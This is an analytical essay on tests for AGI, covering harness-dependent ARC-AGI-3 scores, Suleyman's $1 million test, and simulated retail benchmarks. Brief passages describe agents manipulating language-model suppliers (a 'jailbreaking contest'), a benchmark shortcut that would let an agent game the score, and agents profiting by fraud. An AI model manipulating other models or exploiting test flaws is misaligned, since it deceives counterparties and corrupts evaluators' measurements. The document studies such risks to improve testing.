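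On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of these tasks. That looks harsh for the last two. Willison (2026) reported in August that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. OpenAI published versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It reported that a stronger unreleased model had found the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it.

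The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a "scientific discovery", but there is little doubt about its calibre. For task 10, a footnote to the bet suggests trying 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20. Checking OpenAI's own proofs is a slightly different test, but it is strong evidence that the task is now feasible. Astra also learned unfamiliar games very well in a test described below, but those games are much simpler than most video games, so task 4 is less certain.

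The pass mark of eight out of ten is stricter than it sounds, because AI would have to do all of the other eight tasks if the judges found no book worthy of a Pulitzer and no screenplay worthy of an Oscar. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. An AI with the full range of an ordinary adult's abilities could do the first four and still fail the bet. Eight successes would be good evidence of generality, but a failure would be weak evidence that AI had not reached the level of a typical person.

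### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the release of Astra began "the AGI era". He thought people would look back and say that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had an obvious interest, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of its chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The post was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

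In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, checked the claim against the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It had scored 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

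Many of the other tests had no result for Astra. The only evidence on Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test came from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by its design. The AGI Society cautioned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a different system found it. A company's systems may together have every ability on a list without any one system having them all.

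OpenAI also did not show that Astra met the company's own definition of AGI. It reported no score for the model on GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, according to EconoTimes (2026). Astra's gain over the model it replaced also varied across general measures of ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its Intelligence Index, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But Astra scored far higher than the earlier model on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's benchmark.

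The computer scientist Toby Walsh said in Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. If he is right, any better definition of AGI will require choosing tests and how to weight them, and anyone who dislikes the result can argue for different choices.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it in few moves. To set a human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

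ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set of runs and 99.9 percent in another. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and information during a test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model decides what to write in notes and carries those notes forward. With the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

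The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent with reasoning effort set to "none", but with the standard harness it needed maximum effort to reach 62.7 percent. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Changing the harness helped other models too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had helped its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW, a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level.

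Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that the fair one was 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

The choice of harness depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with features that its maker designed for it and that any developer can use. The disagreement resembles the one over a system that rereads its notes every morning. Somebody studying the model's own memory has reason to prefer the standard harness's score to the adapter's, while the reverse is true for somebody who wants the work done.

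The gap is a serious problem for a pass mark. Suppose a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3. On 3 September, OpenAI could have declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft could have denied it, and both could have quoted ARC Prize. A usable pass mark has to specify the harness, the reasoning effort, the budget and who runs the test, and it needs some margin for error. After the launch, OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement, including a competitor's FrontierMath score that went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the setup and the run. Economic tests have the same problem, since an agent running a business also needs a harness.

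### What is left of a test once AI passes it?

Even a well-specified test may not stay useful. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6 percent, leaving later models almost no room to improve.

The ARC-AGI series has had much the same history. In the 2025 competition on its second version, 1,455 teams competed, and the best scored 24 percent on the private puzzles (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A year later the winner scored 91.25 percent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The third version came out in March 2026, and Astra, using the provider adapter, had nearly completed it by September.

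Critics of fixed tests can reasonably ask what use a target is if it lasts six months. Each time a test is beaten, its designers write a harder one, so scores from different versions aren't comparable and can't be used to track progress from one version to the next. Passing also doesn't settle whether a system is AGI. ARC Prize had said from the start that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be proof of AGI, and after Astra's result it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. To anyone who thinks AGI has arrived, this looks like raising the standard after it has been met.

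The reply is that a passed test still provides exact information. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Everyone can see that the prediction was wrong, which is rare for predictions about AGI. The result covers small games with fixed rules and goals, and it will remain true of them whatever people call the model.

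How much saturation matters depends on what the test is for. A forecaster needs an event that happens once, which saturation provides, but someone tracking progress needs a test that the best systems still partly fail. Hendrycks and colleagues try to meet that need by fixing the tasks and letting graders add new questions when old ones are no longer useful. Their definition can outlast any particular benchmark, but a score of 80 percent may not mean the same thing from one year's questions to the next.

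## What is the Modern Turing Test, and what would count as passing it?

The Modern Turing Test takes place in the real economy, whereas ARC-AGI-3 and most other benchmarks take place inside a computer. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and telling it to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, was then running Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up.

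### What Suleyman proposed

Like other critics of the original Turing test, Suleyman thought that passing it showed little about what AI could achieve. He had complained to Bloomberg that it doesn't show whether a system can plan ahead, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). His own test measures whether a machine can make "a meaningful impact in the world", rather than whether it is "intelligent as such".

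Suleyman expected that, to make the money, the AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts, and create and run marketing campaigns. Each of these jobs affects the others. If the factory delivers three weeks late, for example, the AI has to notice, postpone the advertising and perhaps ask for a discount. Suleyman thought the main technical obstacle was "hierarchical planning", which means breaking a goal into subgoals and fitting the results back together. The AI would also need a reliable memory and up-to-date information on subjects such as components and shipping.

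People could still approve decisions at various points, open the bank account and sign documents, but the AI would do all the other work. In an earlier experiment called HustleGPT, described in Information Age, a person had to carry out the AI's plan. The writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a budget of $100 in March 2023 and asked it to act as an entrepreneur. It told him to buy a cheap domain name and set up a website about eco-friendly products, with links to shops that would pay commission.

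Suleyman calls AI that could pass the test artificial capable intelligence (ACI). In his book *The Coming Wave*, published two months after the article, he defined it as the point at which AI can achieve "complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight", as quoted in *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*. He placed ACI between the AI of 2023 and AGI because he thought public debate had split between those two and was missing the stage that would matter soonest. He argued that most of the world's economic output passes through screens at some point, so an AI that could run a business through a screen could do a large part of the work in most companies, with a few human managers checking what it did.

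Suleyman used "ACI" for both a broad ability and whatever passes the test, though. In Next Big Idea Club's summary of *The Coming Wave*, an AI that can make a million dollars on the internet on its own "is an ACI". The broad ability is much harder to establish. Suleyman wrote that AIs able to pass would also be able to help win elections, run infrastructure and take enemy territory, but success in online retail is weak evidence for any of those. A shop can drop a product that doesn't sell and try another, whereas someone running a power grid can't safely learn by trial and error.

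He also thought there would need to be a conversation, and "likely, a pause", before anyone ran such a system live, because letting AI agents complete tasks in the real world raises serious safety and ethical problems. He didn't say who should pause, for how long, or what would have to happen before they resumed. A pause is also hard to reconcile with his hope that the test would act as a warning, since nobody can pass it without running the system live. A similar complaint, in a column carried by Today in the Markets, is that by the time the test shows ACI has arrived, people may be unable to do much about it. But one agent with $100,000 poses little danger to the economy, so the warning would still be useful if there were a reasonable gap between the first pass and widespread use.

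### What the wording leaves open

Suleyman probably never intended his sentence as a full set of rules. In the book he introduced it with "something like the following" and named Amazon rather than retail platforms in general. The sentence gives a task and a sum of money, but it leaves most of the conditions and the scoring rule open and has no comparison group. He left out the comparison group deliberately, because he wanted to measure effects on the world rather than resemblance to people. Some researchers have since moved in the same direction. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a *Science* article arguing that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussions of AGI, long after researchers stopped using the test as a formal benchmark.

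The vaguest word in the instruction is "make", which could refer to revenue, the final bank balance or profit. An agent that bought $100,000 of stock, sold it at cost and repeated this ten times would have $1 million in revenue and no profit. A final balance of $1 million would require a profit of $900,000, while a profit of $1 million would require a final balance of $1.1 million. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* interprets the goal as profit, which is the most natural reading of an instruction to make money from an investment.

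The time limit of "a few months" matters nearly as much. An agent that reinvests everything must more than double its money every month to multiply it by ten in three months. It needs growth of 47 percent a month to do so in six months, and 21 percent a month to do so in twelve. The AI commentator Nina Schick used six months when she restated the test in a 2024 speech, according to Analytics India Magazine. With no time limit, the test would be trivial. The electronics site Hackaday joked that a spreadsheet that picked mutual funds could pass if it had long enough. At a return of 10 percent a year, that would take about 24 years.

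Suleyman also didn't say which costs to subtract. An agent that used $3,000 of computing a day would use $1.1 million of it in a year, more than its entire profit. Human labour is even easier to hide. If the agent's developers spend their evenings answering customers, or an engineer fixes its software whenever it gets stuck, the business gets free work that other businesses would have to pay for.

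It is also unclear how much oversight counts as "minimal". A person who rejects nine product ideas and approves the tenth has more or less chosen the product, even though the AI proposed it. In a passage quoted by *Book review*, a review of *The Coming Wave* on the forum LessWrong, Suleyman distinguished between passing with "a few minor human interventions" and passing "fully autonomously", and expected the second to take longer. A news report that an AI had passed could mean either. One commenter on Hackaday predicted that most people would cheat by testing whether a person could make the money by following an AI's instructions, which is roughly what HustleGPT did.

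The instruction sets no limit on attempts, so a company could run fifty agents and report only the one that succeeded. It also doesn't exclude borrowed advantages. An established seller's account comes with reviews and a high place in search results, which a newcomer might need months to earn. Fame could help even more, since people might buy a mug just because a famous AI designed it. These advantages are worth money, so they effectively add to the $100,000.

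Suleyman wrote that the AI "would need to" design products and negotiate with manufacturers, but this is only what he expected making the money to involve. An agent could follow the instruction without designing anything, for example by buying scarce trading cards and reselling them at a higher price.

### How a forecasting question filled the gaps

Anyone betting on the test has to settle at least some of these points. Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) keeps Suleyman's wording in its title and sets a deadline at the end of 2029. A question on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, defines a pass more fully.

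Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* requires an AI to make a net income of at least $1 million within 12 months, starting with at most $100,000. A credible description of the success had to appear by August 2026. The AI may hire people or use volunteers, but it must make the final decisions. For example, it can employ a designer, but it must either decide whether the design is good enough or approve a method for deciding, such as asking an employee or running a poll. The system's owners may do anything that the law requires a human to do.

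The rule about decisions improves on "minimal oversight" because chief executives delegate nearly everything, and it would be odd to fail an AI for doing the same. Judges can also check the records to see who made the final decisions on the product, the price and the supplier.

But the Manifold question still leaves large gaps. "Net income" normally means income after costs, but the criteria don't specify whether computing or the owners' time counts as a cost, and volunteers' work appears not to. The criteria also set no limit on attempts and no rule about fame or existing accounts. The standard of proof is low too. A credible blog post from the company itself could be enough, though the company would have an interest in announcing a pass. That may be acceptable for a play-money bet, but it would be a poor basis for a contract or a safety decision.

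### How far could luck take an agent?

An agent with no business skill could pass by gambling. The standard way to study this is the gambler's ruin problem. In Sigman's (2009) version, a gambler bets one unit at a time until they reach a target or run out of money.

Suppose many agents start with $100,000 each and make only fair bets, which on average neither gain nor lose money. However they bet, their average wealth stays at $100,000. If each continues until it has either $1 million or nothing, one in ten must end up with $1 million to keep the average at $100,000. So at fair odds, no betting system gives an agent more than a 1 in 10 chance of multiplying its money by ten.

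Unfavourable odds reduce the chance by an amount that depends on the size of the bets. Suppose the agent makes even-money bets and wins each with a probability of 49 percent. It reaches $1 million in about 8.3 percent of attempts if it bets $100,000 at a time, but in less than 1 percent if it bets $10,000 at a time. When the odds are bad, a few large bets work better than many small ones, so an agent with no real advantage is more likely to pass the test if it bets recklessly.

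Credit raises the limit because the agent can also lose other people's money. If it could run up $100,000 in debts to suppliers and never pay them, its chance at fair odds would rise from 10 percent to 18 percent.

Many companies may try the test, so one could pass by luck even if each agent has only a 10 percent chance. If ten agents each gamble independently at fair odds, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one passes is therefore about 65 percent, and news coverage would focus on a success rather than the failures.

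Requiring an agent to pass at least three of five independent runs makes this far less likely. The gambler's probability of doing so is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 percent. The table compares the gambler with agents that have a better chance in each run.

| Chance of passing one run | At least one of ten such agents passes a single run | One such agent passes at least three of five runs |
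|---|---|---|
| 10% (gambling at fair odds) | 65% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 97% | 16% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 68% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 94% |

Requiring more than one successful run makes a pass stronger evidence of skill. If five of 100 agents are skilled enough to pass 60 percent of the time and the other 95 gamble at fair odds, with a 10 percent chance of passing, then about three skilled agents and nine or ten gamblers will pass a single run. Roughly three-quarters of the winners will have been lucky. If agents must pass at least three of five runs, about three skilled agents and one gambler will succeed.

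The stricter rule costs more, since five runs need $500,000 in stakes. It also fails most agents with a 30 percent chance of success per run, even though that is three times the best chance fair gambling could offer. And it only works if the runs are independent. Five copies of the same model might all choose the same product in the same month and then succeed or fail together, which would make five runs little better than one.

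Research on human success supports this suspicion of single results. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model in which adding more competing firms makes the firm with the most variable results more likely to win, whatever its average. The paper also cites a study of 8,297 acts on the US music charts, in which acts that reached places 22 to 30 had better prospects for their next single than acts in the top 20, whose success had depended more on luck.

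Suleyman's choice of retail rules out pure gambling, such as taking the money to a casino or buying stock options. The agent has to obtain goods, pay fees and wait for customers, which leaves time for only a few rounds of buying and selling. Unsold goods usually keep some value, so the agent needn't lose all its money if a product fails. Retail bets can also be much better than fair, because a business that buys cheaply and sells well makes money on average. The 1 in 10 limit doesn't apply to such bets, and finding them is a large part of business skill.

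But the instruction lets an agent spend the full $100,000 on one novelty toy. If the toy becomes a craze and the agent doubles its money with each batch, it will have $1.6 million after four batches. If one toy in ten does that well and the rest are worthless, the agent will pass as often as the gambler. A commenter on Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) made this point about fashion and gag gifts, where nearly everything fails but an occasional hit makes a fortune. Repeated runs are a better solution than limiting how much an agent may spend on one product, because they leave the agent free to choose its strategy, and many real founders bet everything on a single idea.

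### Objections and replies

Hackaday's main objection was that most people would fail the test, so by this measure most people aren't intelligent. A further objection, on Language Log, was that plenty of capable people would be bad at developing products or wouldn't want to try. Suleyman can fairly reply that he wasn't measuring intelligence, though naming his test after Turing's may have contributed to the confusion. An AI that passed reliably would be important even if few people could do the same. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Language Log, pointed out that anyone who can reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million will soon have a great deal of wealth and power. Four successive tenfold returns would turn $100,000 into $1 billion, though few retail products could grow that far.

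The objection does show that failing the test means little. An AI as good as an average shopkeeper would almost certainly fail, yet it could already replace many shopkeepers, so a pass would come too late to warn someone worried about jobs.

According to Language Log, people in other fields would probably also choose other tasks, such as managing a lawsuit, running and publishing a psychology experiment, or planning a home renovation. These need much the same planning and negotiation as a retail business. Retail is easier to score because customers' spending determines the result, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. That is a good reason to include a business among several tests, but not to make it the only one.

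Other critics objected to using money as the measure. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the 'New Turing Test'* mocked the idea that the people best at getting rich must be the smartest, and asked whether the AI's product would help anyone. The column in Today in the Markets took the choice as a sign of a technology culture that values profit above social usefulness, and suggested that an AI could instead look for a new way to cut carbon emissions. Suleyman told the columnist that $1 million was a "quick heuristic", easy to measure and understandable in a split second.

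His defence is reasonable for a public warning. It might take years to find out whether an AI's idea had reduced emissions, and experts would disagree about what would have happened without it, whereas money is much easier to count. The defence is weaker if $1 million becomes an industry goal, which was a concern raised in the column and would be another goal lottery.

The most practical objection is that the test rewards harmful ways of making money. The instruction doesn't forbid fake reviews, counterfeit goods, misleading advertising or unsafe products, and a short deadline makes them more attractive. For example, a faulty phone charger might sell well for three months before it causes a fire. Suleyman mentioned product liability as one of the things the AI would have to handle, but he set no penalty for getting it wrong.

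Failing any run that involves serious fraud or illegality would deal with the worst of this. It wouldn't exclude legal products that are merely useless, and trying to exclude those would bring back the human judges that a money test avoids. An agent that made $1 million by fraud would fail under this rule, but safety researchers would want to know about it, because it would have shown an ability at least as worrying as honest success. Testers should therefore publish such failures along with the passes.

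### A usable set of pass criteria

The following rules use Suleyman's two sums of money and Manifold's criteria for profit, time and decisions. The other figures are choices that testers could reasonably change, but only before the test begins.

1. The agent makes a net profit of at least $1 million, before income tax and without counting the original stake. Unsold stock counts for nothing.
2. It starts with no more than $100,000. Testers subtract all debts, and nobody adds money or guarantees a loan.
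3. It has 12 months from its first purchase. The accounts stay open for another 90 days so that refunds, late bills and safety complaints count.
4. Testers charge the business for computing at list prices and for all human work at market wages, including the work of volunteers and the agent's developers.
5. The agent has the final say on products, prices, suppliers and advertising. People may perform acts that the law or the platform reserves for humans, and may stop the agent for safety reasons. They record every intervention, and a run fails if they use one to steer the business.
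6. Developers name the model and the harness beforehand and change neither during the run.
7. The agent sells goods to ordinary customers through a new account, with no existing brand, reviews or followers. Nobody reveals that an AI is taking the test until it is over, unless the law or the platform requires it.
8. Serious fraud, illegal sales, fake reviews or knowingly selling dangerous goods fails the run, however much money it made.
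9. Developers register five runs in advance, in different product categories, and the agent must pass at least three. They publish all five results, and if they start another series they publish that too.
10. An independent auditor checks the bank records, the platform's sales data and the agent's logs.

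## How well do AI agents run simulated businesses?

Five live runs of the Modern Turing Test would tie up $500,000 for up to a year, and the agents might well lose most of it. Many researchers have instead used simulated tests, in which the agent runs a business in a computer model of a market and its score is the money it has at the end.

### Why researchers simulate

Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Business Arena* that a live business is the wrong place to test an agent first. Its mistakes could waste money, mislead customers or break the law, and nobody could undo the losses. Researchers also can't hold a real market constant between tests of different models, so they couldn't tell whether a better result came from the model or from market conditions. In a simulation, every model can face the same customers, suppliers and storms. Simulations are also cheap. Sugiura, Hattori and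 colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, simulated 90 days of a small coffee trade for an average of $124 in model fees.

The drawback of a simulated business is that somebody has to invent the market. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It takes 3,000 to 6,000 steps and buys from suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The products have real names, but a language model invented the prices and the demand, and language models also play the suppliers. A supplier's prices can therefore change from run to run, and a persuasive agent may talk a supplier into selling at a loss. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *E-Commerce Bench* that this can turn a business test into a "jailbreaking contest", which the agent wins by manipulating another model.

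### A year in E-Commerce Bench

In August 2026, Fan and colleagues published the simulation closest to Suleyman's test. The agent starts with ¥100,000 (about $14,000) and trades on a simulated Chinese online marketplace for the calendar year 2026, aiming to finish with as much money as possible. It can run up to four shops at once, choosing from 12 types such as fashion or pet supplies. It has 18 tools for jobs such as finding suppliers, setting prices and shipping orders. The 6,886 products and 576 suppliers come from data on Taobao and Tmall, two shopping sites owned by Alibaba.

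A fixed formula sets how much customers buy by multiplying a typical day's sales for the product's category by six factors: price, weekends, promotions, the season, events such as storms, and the shop's reputation. In some categories the price factor is e^(−η(r−1)), where r is the agent's price divided by the usual market price and η measures how much customers care about price. If η is 3, charging 10 percent above the usual price cuts sales by 26 percent.

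Two limits then reduce the total, one for the category and one for the whole shop, so an agent can't make large profits by filling one shop with similar products. Each limit multiplies demand by K/(K + D), where D is demand and K is capacity, so it halves sales when demand equals capacity. In one example, the six factors gave 128 sales of an accessory on a Saturday during a promotion, and the limits cut this to nine.

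Suppliers also follow fixed rules. Each has a hidden minimum price and opens negotiations about halfway between that and the usual market price. A program sets every counter-offer, and it concedes less to an agent that has raised its own bid quickly. A language model puts the offers into words but can't change the price. About a quarter of the suppliers (152) cheat. Some overcharge, and they promise discounts that never come, invent deadlines or sell a useless membership. Others quote honest prices, then deliver faulty goods or only 60 to 70 percent of the order.

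The agent's memory is also limited. When the record of its work reaches 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness deletes the oldest exchanges, about half of the record. Only 20 notes that the agent writes for itself are safe from deletion.

A simulated day goes like this:

1. At 08:00 the simulator charges for running the shops and storing goods. It works out the previous day's sales from the prices and stock the agent left overnight, and cancels any order that has waited more than two days for shipping. It then releases the money for goods shipped nine days earlier, delivers new stock and updates each shop's reputation.
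2. The agent sees the date and any news, plus a warning if its bank balance won't cover the day's running costs. Everything else uses up part of a ten-hour working day. Checking the bank balance, the warehouse and one shop takes 30 minutes.
3. It ships the new orders, which takes 20 minutes a time. Faster shipping costs more but leads to fewer returns.
4. It bargains for stock, at 30 minutes a message. On day 83 of one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wanted 50 packs of herbal pills that usually sell for ¥199.75. It offered ¥102 and the supplier asked for ¥131.44. The agent pointed out that it had paid ¥103.11 last time, but after two more rounds it settled for ¥116.74. The supplier's hidden minimum was ¥101.27. The order cost ¥5,837, payable at once.
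5. It puts newly arrived goods on sale, changes prices if it wants to, and moves its released earnings from the platform's wallet to the bank.
6. It ends the day, or the clock reaches 18:00 and jumps to the next morning.

Because payment comes so late, a profitable shop can still run out of cash. A typical order of 40 items costs ¥2,447 on the first day and brings in no money until day 16. The business goes bankrupt if its bank balance is negative for ten mornings in a row, even if its wallet holds enough to cover the debt. On 66 of the 177 mornings when an agent was overdrawn, it had left the missing money in its wallet.

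### Rich, bankrupt and cheated

Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an average of ¥1,431,425, about 14 times its starting money. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged ¥805,000. Three models ended with less than they started with, and ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy.

Some of the averages come from very uneven runs. GPT-5.5 came third with an average of ¥702,000, but two of its five runs ended in bankruptcy on day 17, after it had spent its cash on stock and before any revenue had arrived. The other three must have averaged nearly ¥1.2 million, so any single run would have been a poor guide to its overall performance.

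GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 16th of the 18 models at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. It spent about 18 percent of its stock purchases on them, an average of ¥689,000 a year. Claude Opus 4.7 spent almost nothing on such suppliers and was also the best negotiator, yet it ended with only ¥259,000. Most of the scams still deliver goods that the agent can sell, so being cheated costs less than it sounds. A score that counts only money is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent can tell whom to trust, and real fraudsters may deliver less.

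Sixteen of the 18 models got worse deals from honest suppliers in the second half of the year than in the first, despite having more experience. Deleted records may be part of the reason, since an agent can't hold a supplier to a price it no longer has on record. But only 2 percent of the models' actions involved their notes, and Fan and colleagues couldn't separate the possible causes.

The simulation also contains an accidental shortcut. Suppliers' email addresses end in a number, and within each category the honest suppliers have the lower numbers. An agent that found this pattern could have avoided every fraudulent supplier without knowing anything about business. The models seem to have missed it, because they contacted fraudulent suppliers about as often as chance would predict.

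### Has an agent already passed in simulation?

GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money by more than ten. Its five results had a standard deviation of ¥314,000, small enough that at least three of them must have been profits of ¥1 million or more. That would meet the requirement of three successes in five runs if Suleyman's sums were in yuan and his market were simulated, but these are large differences from his actual test.

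| | Suleyman's test | E-Commerce Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 | ¥100,000, about $14,000 |
| Final money | $1 million | ¥1.43 million for the best model, about $200,000 |
| Time | "A few months" | 365 simulated days |
| Products | The AI researches and designs them | The agent picks them from a catalogue |
| Marketing | The AI creates and runs campaigns | The agent joins scheduled promotions |
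| Customers | Real people, who can buy elsewhere | A formula, with no rival sellers |
| Human help | Some approvals and paperwork | None |

The currency matters because the same limits on demand would keep an agent that started with seven times as much money from making seven times the profit. Time matters too, since GPT-5.6 Sol's money grew by an average of 25 percent a month and at that rate would not quite double in three months. The simulation also doesn't charge for computing.

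All five runs took place in the same simulated year, with the same storms and suppliers, so they show that the model could succeed repeatedly in one market. That is weaker evidence than success in five different markets. The agent had no human help, which is a stricter autonomy requirement than Suleyman's. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently buy, price, ship and manage cash for a whole year well enough to grow a business quickly. The simulation does not show whether it could find a product that real people want.

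### A harsher result in Business Arena

Agents look much less capable in the simulation by Pan and colleagues, also from August 2026. An agent starts with $80,000 and runs a shop that sells to businesses in several countries. It has more than 60 tools and can write and run its own programs. It competes with 60 scripted sellers, some of whom undercut their rivals while others hold out for high prices. Freight and tariffs differ by country, and tariffs can change suddenly. The agent needs a permit to sell some products in a particular country.

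Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished with an average of $188,488, and the worst averaged $20,856. Agents lost money in 51 percent of runs, and only four models kept at least their starting capital in every run.

Fines account for much of the losses. The fine for selling without a permit is at least $500 for the first sale and rises to at least $2,500 by the fifth. Ten such sales cost at least $20,000, a quarter of the starting money. For each of the six lowest-ranked models, average fines exceeded three-fifths of the average loss. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost about $39,000 and paid about $40,000 in fines, so it might have roughly broken even if it had applied for its permits. These models lost money partly because they failed at paperwork, which is part of running a business but a different skill from buying and selling.

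Pan and colleagues also wrote strategies as ordinary programs with access only to the information the agents had. The best reached $436,195. It started with small purchases of many products, estimated demand in each country, and revised the estimates as sales came in. Then it put more money into whatever was selling and sold off the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only about 30 percent as much profit. The comparison slightly favors the written strategy, since the people who wrote it had also designed the market and presumably knew what would work in it. But several of their other strategies, which traded quite differently, also beat most of the models.

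These programs also helped to check construct validity: if the simulation measures business skill, sensible behaviour should beat foolish behaviour. A strategy that used evidence about demand to choose its products made $144,069, compared with $80,433 for one that bought only the cheapest products and $65,816 for one that bought in bulk indiscriminately. Pricing close to cost brought plenty of orders but left the shop with $35,697.

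### Why the two tests disagree

The most obvious difference is that Business Arena lasts 30 simulated days and E-Commerce Bench lasts 365. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader in Business Arena, multiplied its money by 2.4 in 30 days. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money by 14 in E-Commerce Bench, which is average growth of 24 percent every 30 days. Gemini's money therefore grew faster, even though it was in the supposedly harder test. The comparison is rough, because Business Arena fits a year of festivals into 30 days and gives agents stock at the start, but the difference in total gains doesn't show that E-Commerce Bench's market was six times as easy.

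The two tests also differ in which mistakes hurt an agent. In E-Commerce Bench, an agent that manages its cash badly goes bankrupt, but it needs no permits and has no competitors. In Business Arena, it needs permits and has competitors. Running costs probably explain less of the difference in results. Business Arena charges $200 a day, or 0.25 percent of the starting money, plus a charge for holding stock. Four of the most expensive shops in E-Commerce Bench cost about 0.5 percent a day.

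E-Commerce Bench has no expert strategy to compare with the agents, so nobody knows whether ¥1.43 million is close to the most anyone could make in that market or a small fraction of it. Without their own strategies for comparison, Pan and colleagues could have reported simply that the best agents more than doubled their money in a month.

The ranking of the models changes too:

| Model | E-Commerce Bench: final money ÷ stake | Rank of 18 | Business Arena: final money ÷ stake | Rank of 15 |
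|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.1 | 2 | 2.1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.0 | 3 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 4 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 4.2 | 5 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.7 | 7 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.9 | 12 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3 | 14 | 2.4 | 1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did well in both Business Arena and E-Commerce Bench, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena and 14th in E-Commerce Bench, where it went bankrupt in two of five runs. The harness may be part of the reason, because agents can write programs in Business Arena but not in E-Commerce Bench. Gemini wrote one that calculated the full cost of selling each product in each country, and it undercut competitors only when it could keep a margin of 15 percent. In Sugiura and colleagues' coffee simulation, the two most successful models also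 relied heavily on scripts they had written.

Luck also affects the scores. Pan and colleagues estimate that lasting differences between models account for 63 percent of the variation in scores from single runs, and 94 percent of the variation in averages of ten. E-Commerce Bench uses five runs, for which the figure would be 89 percent if its results were equally variable. But all of Business Arena's main results come from one simulated market, so more runs wouldn't show whether Gemini would still lead in a different market.

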